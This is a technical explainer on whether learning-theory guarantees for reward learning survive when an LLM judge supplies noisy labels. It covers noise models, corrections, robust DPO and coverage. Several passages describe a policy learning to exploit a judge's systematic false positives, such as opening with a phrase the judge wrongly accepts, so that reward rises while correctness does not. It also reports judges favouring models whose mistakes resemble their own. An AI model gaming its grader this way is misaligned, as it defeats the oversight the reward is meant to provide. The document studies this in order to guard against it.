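# Reward learning from noisy labels: do its theoretical guarantees hold when the labels come from an LLM judge?

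## How rewards are learned from labels, and what the theorems assume

Reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers. A person can still grade an answer for helpfulness, or pick the more helpful of two. Reward learning turns these labels into a reward, a number for each response, and trains the system to produce responses with high rewards.

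Some of the labels will be wrong. Many theorems still guarantee that the learner ends up with a good reward function, or with good behaviour, if the errors meet certain conditions. Those conditions fit the errors of a tired or careless human annotator fairly well. But LLM judges, large language models that grade the output of other models, now do much of the labelling, and it is far from obvious that their errors meet the same conditions.

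### The training loop

The system under training is the policy. For a language model, this means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each response has a true reward, the score it deserves by the designer's intention, which in most applications nobody observes. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A label source (a person, a program or an LLM judge) grades the responses or compares them in pairs.
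3. The grades serve directly as rewards, or else the designer fits a reward model to them, a function that can score responses without a label.
4. An algorithm raises the probability of responses with high rewards and lowers that of the others. The changed policy then writes the next batch.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train policies for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices to predict reward, while training the policy on its predictions. They used a fitted reward function because the policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade all of it would have been too expensive.

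Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In the last stage, the policy answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model alone scored the answers.

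LLM judges took over much of this work because they are cheaper and faster than people and can grade far more responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. A run that samples 256 responses at each of a thousand steps needs 256,000 grades. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7* on synthetic data, replacing human labelers with LLMs became workable only once GPT-4-class models arrived.

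### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices between pairs to a score for each response, one needs a model of how the choices come about. Nearly all of the literature uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses *a* and *b* have rewards r(a) and r(b), the labeller prefers *a* with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Fitting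 the reward model means choosing the r that makes the observed choices most probable.

A label that favours the worse response is therefore not necessarily a harmful error. When the rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that 27% of labels will favour the worse response, and the frequency of these labels is needed to estimate how far apart the two responses are. Mistakes cause problems when the formula does not predict them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for one such kind by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. With that correction, the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%.

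Some methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the implied reward of a response is, up to a scale factor, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. These methods use the same labels and make the same assumptions about them.

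### Pass-or-fail rewards and GRPO

A simpler label is often available for mathematics and code. A verifier, meaning any automatic checker, accepts a response (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). It may be a rule that compares final answers, a suite of software tests or an LLM judge.

The usual training algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into sampling several responses to the same prompt, scoring each, normalizing the scores within the group, and updating the policy. The normalized score of response i, its advantage, is

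A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an algebra problem and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts a third answer that is wrong, all three accepted answers get +1.29. The wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly as the two correct ones, whose advantage has fallen by a quarter. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

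### Error rates and Youden's index

A pass-or-fail judge can go wrong in two ways, and it pays to count them separately. Take an invented test of 1,000 responses whose correctness is known:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong responses | 180 | 420 | 600 |

The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the judge rejects, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 180 out of 600, or 30%. Youden's index, written J, is one minus both rates:

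J = 1 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.60.

J is the difference between the average reward this judge gives to correct responses (0.9) and to wrong ones (0.3), so here J = 0.6. A perfect judge has J = 1. When J = 0, the labels carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, the judge gives wrong responses a higher average reward than correct ones.

A judge can have high accuracy even when J = 0. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of responses regardless of their quality has J = 0, but if 90% of the responses in a test set are correct, its verdicts will be right 82% of the time. A judge's high accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test responses are correct.

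### Independent noise

The theorems assume independent noise, which means that the probability of a label error depends at most on the true label and on no other property of the response. A clerk who types exam results into a computer and hits the wrong key once in fifty entries comes close to this, because the slips are unrelated to the candidates and average out over many entries. An examiner who passes weak scripts in neat handwriting breaks the assumption. Having this examiner mark more scripts does not help, because the same preference affects all the marks.

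Errors like the examiner's are response-dependent, meaning their probability varies with features of the response such as its style or format. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling the two kinds of error random and systematic. The distinction also matters for J. Under independent noise, both error rates depend only on the judge, so they stay fixed as the policy changes. When errors are response-dependent, the false positive rate is an average over the wrong responses the policy currently produces, so it changes as those responses change.

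*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves its results under two models of label noise. One flips each preference label with a fixed probability. The other makes a wrong label more likely when the true rewards of the two responses are close, a mild relaxation that still doesn't allow for a labeler's preference for a certain style. The paper also cites reports that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular human preference dataset, are noise. Theorems about independent noise can tolerate that rate, but they are much less able to tolerate systematic errors. Lambert calls human preference data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". If that is right, switching from human labelers to LLM judges replaces random errors, which the theory handles well, with systematic errors, which the independence assumption excludes.

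### Bounded corruption

A second group of theorems assumes only bounded corruption, meaning that at most a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. The errors can follow any pattern, including the worst one an adversary could choose. For example, if ε is 2%, up to 200 labels in a fixed dataset of 10,000 can be wrong, without anyone knowing which ones they are or whether they are the most damaging ones.

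An LLM judge may consistently mistake a certain kind of bad answer for a good one. At first, for example, one answer in a hundred might be of that kind. A model trained on rewards learned from the judge's labels can then learn to give such answers most of the time, which raises the judge's error rate even though the judge hasn't changed. An upper bound on the error rate measured before training therefore depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge, and may not hold after training.

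The assumption places few restrictions on the pattern of errors but strictly limits their number. It is therefore not just a more general version of independent noise, because a labeller who flips 30% of labels at random satisfies the independence assumption but exceeds a 5% limit.

### Realizability

Every learner searches within some class of functions, such as all straight lines or all functions that a neural network of a given size can compute. Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to that class. For example, if a taxi driver charges a fixed sum plus a price per kilometre, a straight line fitted to enough receipts will recover the tariff. But a straight line can't capture how comfortable people feel at different room temperatures, no matter how many people are surveyed, because comfort rises and then falls as the room warms.

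The Bradley-Terry model makes its own realizability assumption, which is easy to overlook because it is usually stated as part of a definition. For example, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) defines the model by positing that an underlying reward function exists. But some preferences may not fit any reward function. If a diner reliably picks fish over steak, steak over pasta and pasta over fish, no scores for the three dishes can reproduce those choices. With an LLM judge, a reward function can also fit the judge's preferences exactly and still not match the designer's.

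### Coverage

Coverage requires the labelled data to include the kinds of response the final policy will give. It concerns which responses are labelled, so it can fail even when every label is correct. For example, a driving instructor who has only watched pupils on dry roads may judge that driving without error and still not know which pupils can drive safely on ice.

Training on a fixed dataset makes the problem worse. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline training, which uses only preference data collected beforehand, from online training, which gathers new labels as the policy changes. InstructGPT's data collection was closer to offline. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained policies and some from policies optimized against a reward model. When the optimized policy wrote text that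 earlier policies had not, the reward model was extrapolating. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting feedback during training kept their policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

An LLM judge that grades every new response as it appears solves the coverage problem in one sense, because every response gets a label. But the designer estimates J from a test set, and that estimate needs coverage just as a reward model does.

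### Two ways for judge and policy to go wrong together

The mistakes of an LLM judge can correlate with the policy for two different reasons, and discussions of "correlated errors" often run them together.

Shared errors are mistakes that the judge and the policy both make because they have common training data, architecture or lineage. If both models learned the same wrong date for a treaty, the policy will write it and the judge will accept it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judges to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers. All nine judges gave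 higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. The study also found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, so a more capable judge does not necessarily make more independent errors.

Policy-driven errors are judge errors whose frequency changes because the policy changes what it produces. They can occur even when the judge and the policy are unrelated models. Suppose a judge never rejects a correct response, and accepts a wrong one only if it opens with a certain stock phrase. At the start, 1% of wrong responses open that way, so the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. If the policy comes to use the phrase every time, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero, even though the judge hasn't changed. Such an error is exploitable, meaning that it is a response-dependent false positive that the policy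 can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues point out that a policy may also learn to avoid systematic errors, for instance by abandoning a format in which the judge wrongly rejects correct answers. Rad and colleagues allow for drifting error rates in their analysis, but J then determines only the direction of learning at a given moment.

Shared errors violate independence even in a dataset that never changes. Their number may well stay under a fixed ceiling, in which case a theorem about bounded corruption can still apply. Policy-driven errors can exceed that ceiling, and the test set the designer used to measure it may not cover them. The two kinds of error need different remedies. A judge from an unrelated model family should share fewer mistakes with the policy, but it may overrate some stock phrase that the policy can learn to use. Re-measuring the judge on the policy's latest responses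 would expose the problem, provided that the grader used for the check does not make the same mistake.

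## Theorems on classification from noisy labels

A reward model fitted to pass-or-fail labels is a classifier that predicts whether a response is correct. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, and reward-learning researchers have borrowed their noise models.

In all of these models an example consists of an instance x (here, a prompt with a response) and a true label, correct or wrong. The learner sees a noisy label instead and looks for a rule that matches the true labels on new instances from the same source. Below, η is the noise rate and ε is the error that the designer will tolerate in the learned rule. (The earlier discussion of bounded corruption used ε for the corrupted share.)

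### Random classification noise

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies the mildest case, in which each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the example. Its illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. A search occasionally misses a stash, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

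Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule whose true error is d. It disagrees with a noisy label if exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at the rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η. Any rule with an error above ε disagrees more often, by at least ε(1 − 2η). The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the number needed here grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with almost clean labels, learning takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise, 100 times as many at 45% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. Both error rates equal η here, so J = 1 − 2η and the number of labels needed grows as 1/J².

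The learner does not need to know η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η and every other rule disagrees more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η. This relies on realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is on the list. If it is not, the lowest rate combines label noise with the best available rule's own errors.

At η = 1/2, the labels are coin tosses and no method works. Computation can fail at much lower η, because Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules. In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that η is the same for every example. Im and Li make the same assumption about comparisons when they use a fixed flip probability for preference labels.

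### Class-conditional noise and its correction

A lenient judge accepts many wrong responses and rejects few correct ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) covers this case by letting the two error rates differ. Each rate is still constant, and their sum must be below 1, which is the condition J > 0. This kind of noise is independent, as defined earlier.

Write FN for the false negative rate and FP for the false positive rate. The designer wants to replace each verdict by a number, a for an acceptance and b for a rejection, chosen so that correct responses average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. That gives two equations:

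(1 − FN)·a + FN·b = 1

FP·a + (1 − FP)·b = 0

Subtracting the second from the first leaves J·(a − b) = 1. The second equation also gives b = −FP·(a − b). Therefore

a = (1 − FP)/J and b = −FP/J.

Suppose a judge rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Then J = 0.5, an acceptance counts as 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a rejection counts as −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. Correct responses average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. The correction makes these averages right without repairing any individual label.

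Natarajan and colleagues prove the same for any bounded loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. With the rates above, an accepted response contributes 1.4 times the loss for "correct" minus 0.4 times the loss for "wrong". A rejected one contributes 1.6 times the loss for "wrong" minus 0.6 times the loss for "correct". On average, this corrected loss on the noisy labels equals the original loss on the true labels. The correction also works on rewards in reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

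Correcting the labels increases their variance. The corrected label has variance FN(1 − FN)/J² for correct responses and FP(1 − FP)/J² for wrong ones. In the example these are 0.64 and 0.84, where perfect labels would have none. The following table shows how the variance rises as J shrinks, for a judge whose two error rates are equal. The last column gives the number of independent labels one must average to get a standard error of 0.1.

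| J | Each error rate | Accepted counts as | Rejected counts as | Variance | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |

The main theorem of Natarajan and colleagues has the same dependence on J. It bounds how far the learned rule can fall short of the best rule in its class. The leading term of the bound is the complexity of the class multiplied by a constant and divided by J. For common classes, the complexity shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, so if J is halved, it takes four times as many labels to keep the leading term the same.

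If responses of some kind are correct with probability q, the judge accepts them with probability FP + J·q, which is 0.3 + 0.5q in the example. Without the correction, a learner that approves whatever the judge accepts more than half the time approves everything with q above 0.4 instead of 0.5. Raising the cut-off for the judge's acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.55 fixes this, and Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training has the same effect. On a synthetic dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Because FP + J·q rises with q, constant error rates don't change the ranking of responses, even without correction.

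### Where the error rates come from

The correction needs FP and FN, and noisy labels alone do not determine them. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate ranges from 30% for one kind of response to 80% for another. The judge in the example would produce this range if the first kind were always wrong and the second always correct, but so would a perfect judge if 30% of the first kind and 80% of the second were correct. Collecting more noisy labels cannot distinguish these cases.

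One solution is to assume anchor points. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) defines these as instances whose true label is certain and which appear in the data with positive probability. If the data contain both positive and negative anchors, the lowest acceptance rate equals FP and the highest equals 1 − FN. The learner need not know beforehand which instances are anchors. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic, where some answers are clearly right and others clearly wrong, but much less plausible for essay quality.

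The other way is to pay for clean labels. Running the example judge on 100 responses known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong gives J = 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06. For a judge with J = 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.07, too large to establish that the labels carry any information.

Moderate errors in the estimated rates do limited damage as long as the true rates are constant. If the designer believes that the example judge has FN = 10% and FP = 20%, the corrected labels average 0.86 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. The scale is off, but correct responses still rank above wrong ones on average. The problem is more serious when no single pair of rates describes the judge.

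### Massart noise

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, let the probability that a label is flipped vary between instances. The learner knows only that this probability never exceeds a bound η < 1/2. Equivalently, an adversary controls each label with probability η and may flip it or leave it alone.

Under this assumption the learner does not need to know the noise rates, because the more frequent label at every instance is the true one. The condition has to hold at every instance, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two instances, both truly positive. The first makes up 10% of the data and has its label flipped 60% of the time; the second makes up 90% and has its label flipped 48% of the time. The average noise rate, which is also the share of labels the correct rule disagrees with,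 is 49.2%, just below half. A rule that wrongly calls the first instance negative disagrees with only 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%, so the learner chooses it, and more data does not correct the error.

Class-conditional noise is less restrictive on this point. A judge that accepts 60% of all wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones still has J = 0.3, and a learner that knows these rates can adjust its cut-off to account for them. Under Massart noise, the learner doesn't know the rates, so it can't make this adjustment.

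The obstacle here is computation. A number of labels polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to approach OPT, the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the noisy labels, but from 1988 until 2019 nobody had an efficient algorithm guaranteed to reach even 49% error on simple "or" rules with 1% Massart noise. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues found one for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Their algorithm fits a halfspace, keeps its classifications only for instances far enough from the boundary, and repeats the process on the rest.

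The guaranteed error is η + ε, which can be far above OPT. Suppose a judge errs on 2% of responses overall but on 30% of the kind it judges least accurately. OPT is then 2%, and the guarantee is 30%. These figures measure disagreement with the noisy labels. Against the true labels, the stated bound is 2η + ε, which for this judge is 60%, worse than random guessing. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) gives evidence that efficient algorithms that work from estimated averages over the data cannot do much better in general. Better guarantees exist when the instances follow a convenient distribution. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) even allows η to equal 1/2, so some labels may be completely random.

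Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that minimizing a single convex loss over the whole space can do little or no better than chance, even when the two classes are well separated. The logistic loss, the usual choice for reward models, is convex. Their result concerns linear rules, so it does not show that neural reward models fail, but it does rule out a guarantee that would be available under random classification noise.

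### Noise that depends on the instance and the label

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) goes further and lets both error rates be arbitrary functions of the instance. It requires only that they sum to less than 1 at each instance, so that J is positive everywhere.

They show that when the flip probability depends on the instance but is the same for both labels, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. A learner with a flexible enough class of rules can find it, although any remaining excess error may grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest flip probability. At ρ = 45%, that factor is 10.

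This result does not extend to ranking, which is a serious limitation for rewards. Suppose responses of kind A are correct 90% of the time and the judge flips 40% of their labels, while responses of kind B are correct 70% of the time and the judge labels them all correctly. The judge accepts A at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% and B at 70%. Both rates are above one half, so a classifier accepts both kinds, as it should. But a reward fitted to these labels gives B the higher score, even though A is correct more often.

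Menon and colleagues assume that errors are most common on the hardest cases and become rarer as the true label becomes more certain. With a further condition on how the two error rates differ, they can recover the correct ranking. They consider the assumption reasonable for human annotators. In one experiment they flipped 39% of the labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on the ambiguous ones, and an algorithm built for such noise still reached 88% accuracy. A judge that favours a confident tone would break the assumption, because tone has little to do with how hard an answer is to grade.

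If the two error rates can vary freely across instances, classification error has a lower bound that more data cannot reduce. Im and Grigas prove this with three instances. The first is always correct and the second always wrong, so the data contain anchor points. The judge accepts the third exactly 50% of the time. Responses of this kind could be correct two times in three, with the judge rejecting a quarter of the correct ones and making no other errors. They could also be correct one time in three, with the judge accepting a quarter of the wrong ones and making no other errors. Both cases produce identical labels, but the best verdict on the third instance is "correct" in the first case and "wrong" in the second. The anchor points do not help, because they can be used to estimate the error rates only at those points.

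In general, let ρ now be the largest sum of the two error rates at any instance. Every learning method then has a worst-case excess error of at least ρ/16, while fitting the noisy labels without correction has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data. The constants are far apart, but both bounds are proportional to ρ. Im and Grigas conclude that sophisticated corrections have no advantage in the worst case unless the designer adds clean labels or stronger assumptions.

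Recent papers on reward models accept this conclusion. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the correction derived above with separate error rates for each response, which they estimate using a small clean set. They prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the true rates are used, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, instead filters out suspicious labels, and its error bound still includes a term for the noise in the labels that remain.

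### Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) allows errors of any form. With probability η, an adversary replaces a training example with any instance and any label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's current state.

They show that for practically every class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η ≥ ε/(1 + ε), however large the sample. Suppose two candidate rules differ on just one instance, which makes up a share ε of the honest data. Honest examples arrive with probability 1 − η, so the learner sees this instance with its true label at the rate (1 − η)ε. If η is at least that large, the adversary can send the same instance with the opposite label just as often. The learner then sees both labels equally often whichever rule is correct, and either choice risks an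 error of ε. Rearranging η ≥ (1 − η)ε gives η ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 25%, the limit is 20%. At that noise rate, a fifth of all examples are honest copies of the disputed instance, and another fifth are the adversary's copies with the opposite label.

To reach 10% error, a learner can therefore tolerate less than 9.1% malicious noise, but 45% random noise if it has enough data. It also needs much more data as malicious noise approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves a lower bound on the sample size whose first term is of order ε/Δ², where Δ is the distance to the limit. For ε = 10%, this term is 1,000 when Δ is one percentage point and 100,000 when Δ is a tenth of a point.

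In the malicious noise model, an adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples. In the harsher nasty model, the adversary sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt, which is closer to a judge whose errors depend on the response. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether nasty noise is harder to learn from depends on the setting. With unlimited computing time, picking the rule that agrees with the most labels gives an error proportional to the noise rate η in both models. Efficient algorithms that must work for every distribution of instances also tolerate both kinds of noise equally well. But for a fixed distribution, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are learning problems where the rate of nasty noise an efficient algorithm can tolerate is lower than the rate of malicious noise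 by an arbitrarily large factor.

A judge corrupts labels but not instances, which is the case the agnostic model describes. This is the bounded corruption of the previous section, with η as the largest share of wrong labels. If the correct rule belongs to the class, it disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, and so does the rule with the fewest disagreements. The two rules can then differ on at most 2η of the instances, apart from sampling error. For example, if 5% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, even in the worst possible places, the rule with the fewest disagreements would have at most 10% error. However, finding that rule can be computationally intractable. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that for halfspaces, even doing slightly better than chance is intractable in this model.

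### What each model requires of an LLM judge

| Noise model | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | The same error rate, below 50%, on every response |
| Class-conditional noise | One false negative rate for all correct responses and one false positive rate for all wrong ones, with J > 0 and both rates known or estimated |
| Massart noise | Right more often than wrong on every kind of response, however rare |
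| Instance- and label-dependent noise | J > 0 on every kind of response, plus clean labels or assumptions that fix the error rates for each kind |
| Malicious, nasty or agnostic noise | A total share of wrong verdicts well below the error that the designer can tolerate |

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text has an error probability of either 0 or 1 on each response, so if the Massart condition is applied to individual responses, a single mistake violates it. The condition makes sense only if a "kind of response" means a group of responses that the learner cannot tell apart, where some verdicts are right and others wrong. A more capable learner can distinguish more groups, including groups on which the judge is usually wrong, and can then learn the judge's mistakes as if they were part of the task.

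The theorems in all five rows also measure error only on the distribution that supplied the training data, so their guarantees depend on what that distribution covers. Kearns and Li remark that a learned rule may in effect ignore very rare examples, since they add almost nothing to its error. A rule with 1% error meets a target of ε = 0.01 even if it accepts every bad response of one unusual type, and a policy may then learn to write responses of that type.

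## Theorems on reward models and preference optimization

The classification theorems concern how often a learned rule is wrong on examples like those in the training data. A policy trained on a learned reward is trained to produce the responses that score highest, so its performance depends on how large the reward errors are on those responses. Theorems about learning from comparisons therefore need a coverage assumption as well as a noise assumption. Below, n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that describe a response, and ε is again the share or probability of wrong labels.

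### A linear reward with Bradley-Terry noise

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, these could be the activations just before its last layer. They also assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a label favours the worse response only as often as that model predicts. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.

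Their first result bounds the error in the estimated reward differences. Taken as a root mean square over the labelled pairs, it is with high probability at most of order

(1/γ) · √(d/n).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error. The constant γ depends on the largest reward that the features and weights allow. If that reward is 1, then 1/γ is about 5. If it is 5, then 1/γ is about 150, and the same accuracy takes roughly 875 times as many comparisons. When one response is far better than the other, nearly every label favours it, so the labels carry little information about how much better it is.

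Once rewards have been estimated, a learner can choose the response with the highest estimate for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which this policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. This happens because the estimated rewards of responses that rarely appear in the comparisons can be far too high, and the policy tends to choose those responses.

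The remedy is a pessimistic learner, which considers every set of weights within the error bound of its estimate, scores each policy by the lowest value any of those sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the four-response problem, the shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n. In general, the shortfall is at most the reward error above times a coverage factor, which is small if the comparisons represent the features of the best policy's responses well. The comparisons need not represent other responses well, because pessimism keeps the policy away from poorly represented ones. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also think their theorem justifies the penalty in InstructGPT's training that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

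### How coverage links reward error to policy error

Suppose the root-mean-square error over the labelled pairs is 0.01, and that the two responses differ on a certain feature, such as whether they contain a table, in only a fraction c of those pairs.

1. If the weight on this feature is off by e and the other weights are right, the estimated reward difference is off by e in a share c of the pairs and correct in the rest.
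2. The mean squared error is then c·e². Setting this equal to 0.01² gives e = 0.01/√c.
3. A policy that always includes a table carries that error of e in every response it gives.

If the feature differs in 25% of the pairs, e is 0.02. If it differs in 1%, e is 0.1, and if it differs in 0.01%, e is 1, which is a hundred times the error on the labelled pairs. The coverage factor in this example is 1/√c. When c is zero, the labels contain no information about tables.

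If the noise is random, the designer can compensate for a small c by collecting more comparisons, which shrinks the 0.01. But if a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the number of corrupted labels grows with the number of comparisons, and the error stops shrinking.

### Direct preference optimization with random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add a second source of error. The labeller first chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then a random process reverses each label with the same known probability ε, below one half. Their method, robust DPO, applies the correction for class-conditional noise to the DPO loss. For a label that prefers a to b, the corrected loss is

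[(1 − ε) · loss(a over b) − ε · loss(b over a)] / (1 − 2ε).

As in classification, the corrected loss averages out to the loss on the unflipped label.

The guarantee for the policy needs more than this. The policy must be log-linear, which means that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of known features, up to normalization. The class must contain the optimal policy, and the responses of the starting policy, which supplies the pairs, must vary in every feature direction. The trained policy's reward then falls short of the optimum by at most order

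(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

times factors for coverage, the range of rewards and the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Flips therefore leave the dependence on n unchanged and multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for random classification noise. For neural networks, the bound on the parameters contains a term that does not vanish with more data.

Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They first flipped labels at random with probability 40%, so the noise matched the theorem's assumption exactly. Ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88 after 1,000 steps. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

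For real data, Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning ε by cross-validation. If the held-out labels come from the same LLM judge, cross-validation cannot detect the judge's consistent errors. The correction also increases the effect of these errors. In ordinary DPO, each label moves the policy with a weight between 0 and 1. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight, whether the label is right or wrong, and this added amount is 2 at ε = 40%. The policy still moves in the right direction on average if wrong labels are a minority for every kind of response, but it moves faster in the wrong direction on any kind where they are the majority.

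### Mislabelled and uncertain pairs

Im and Li analyse preference optimization without correcting for label noise, so the learner need not know ε. Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses, under both of the noise models described earlier. It assumes data much simpler than an ordinary preference dataset. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, such as yes and no. The prompts' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model) cluster around one direction if the first answer is right and around another if the second is. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, as in typical fine-tuning.

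Under these conditions, the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly with probability at most of order

exp(−d·k² / (5(2 + k))),

where k measures how tightly the embeddings cluster. With 512 dimensions, this expression is about 0.06 at k = 1/4 and 0.00004 at k = 1/2. The bound holds for every flip rate up to a limit just below one half, and apart from a logarithmic factor the limit approaches one half as 1/√n. Random flips thus do little harm to well-separated data until they affect nearly half the labels. For poorly separated data, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²).

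Im and Li observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour. Accuracy withstood more label flips on statements about willingness to make acausal trades than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, which the model's embeddings separate less well.

They expect the theorem to hold even when the flip probability varies between samples, with the average in place of ε. That can be true only if the variation is unrelated to the samples' content. In Angluin and Laird's two-instance example, the learner chose the wrong rule even though the average noise rate was below one half, because the errors were concentrated on one instance.

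### Sparse outliers

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of random flips. They give each comparison i its own offset δ_i, so that the labeller prefers a to b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b) + δ_i))).

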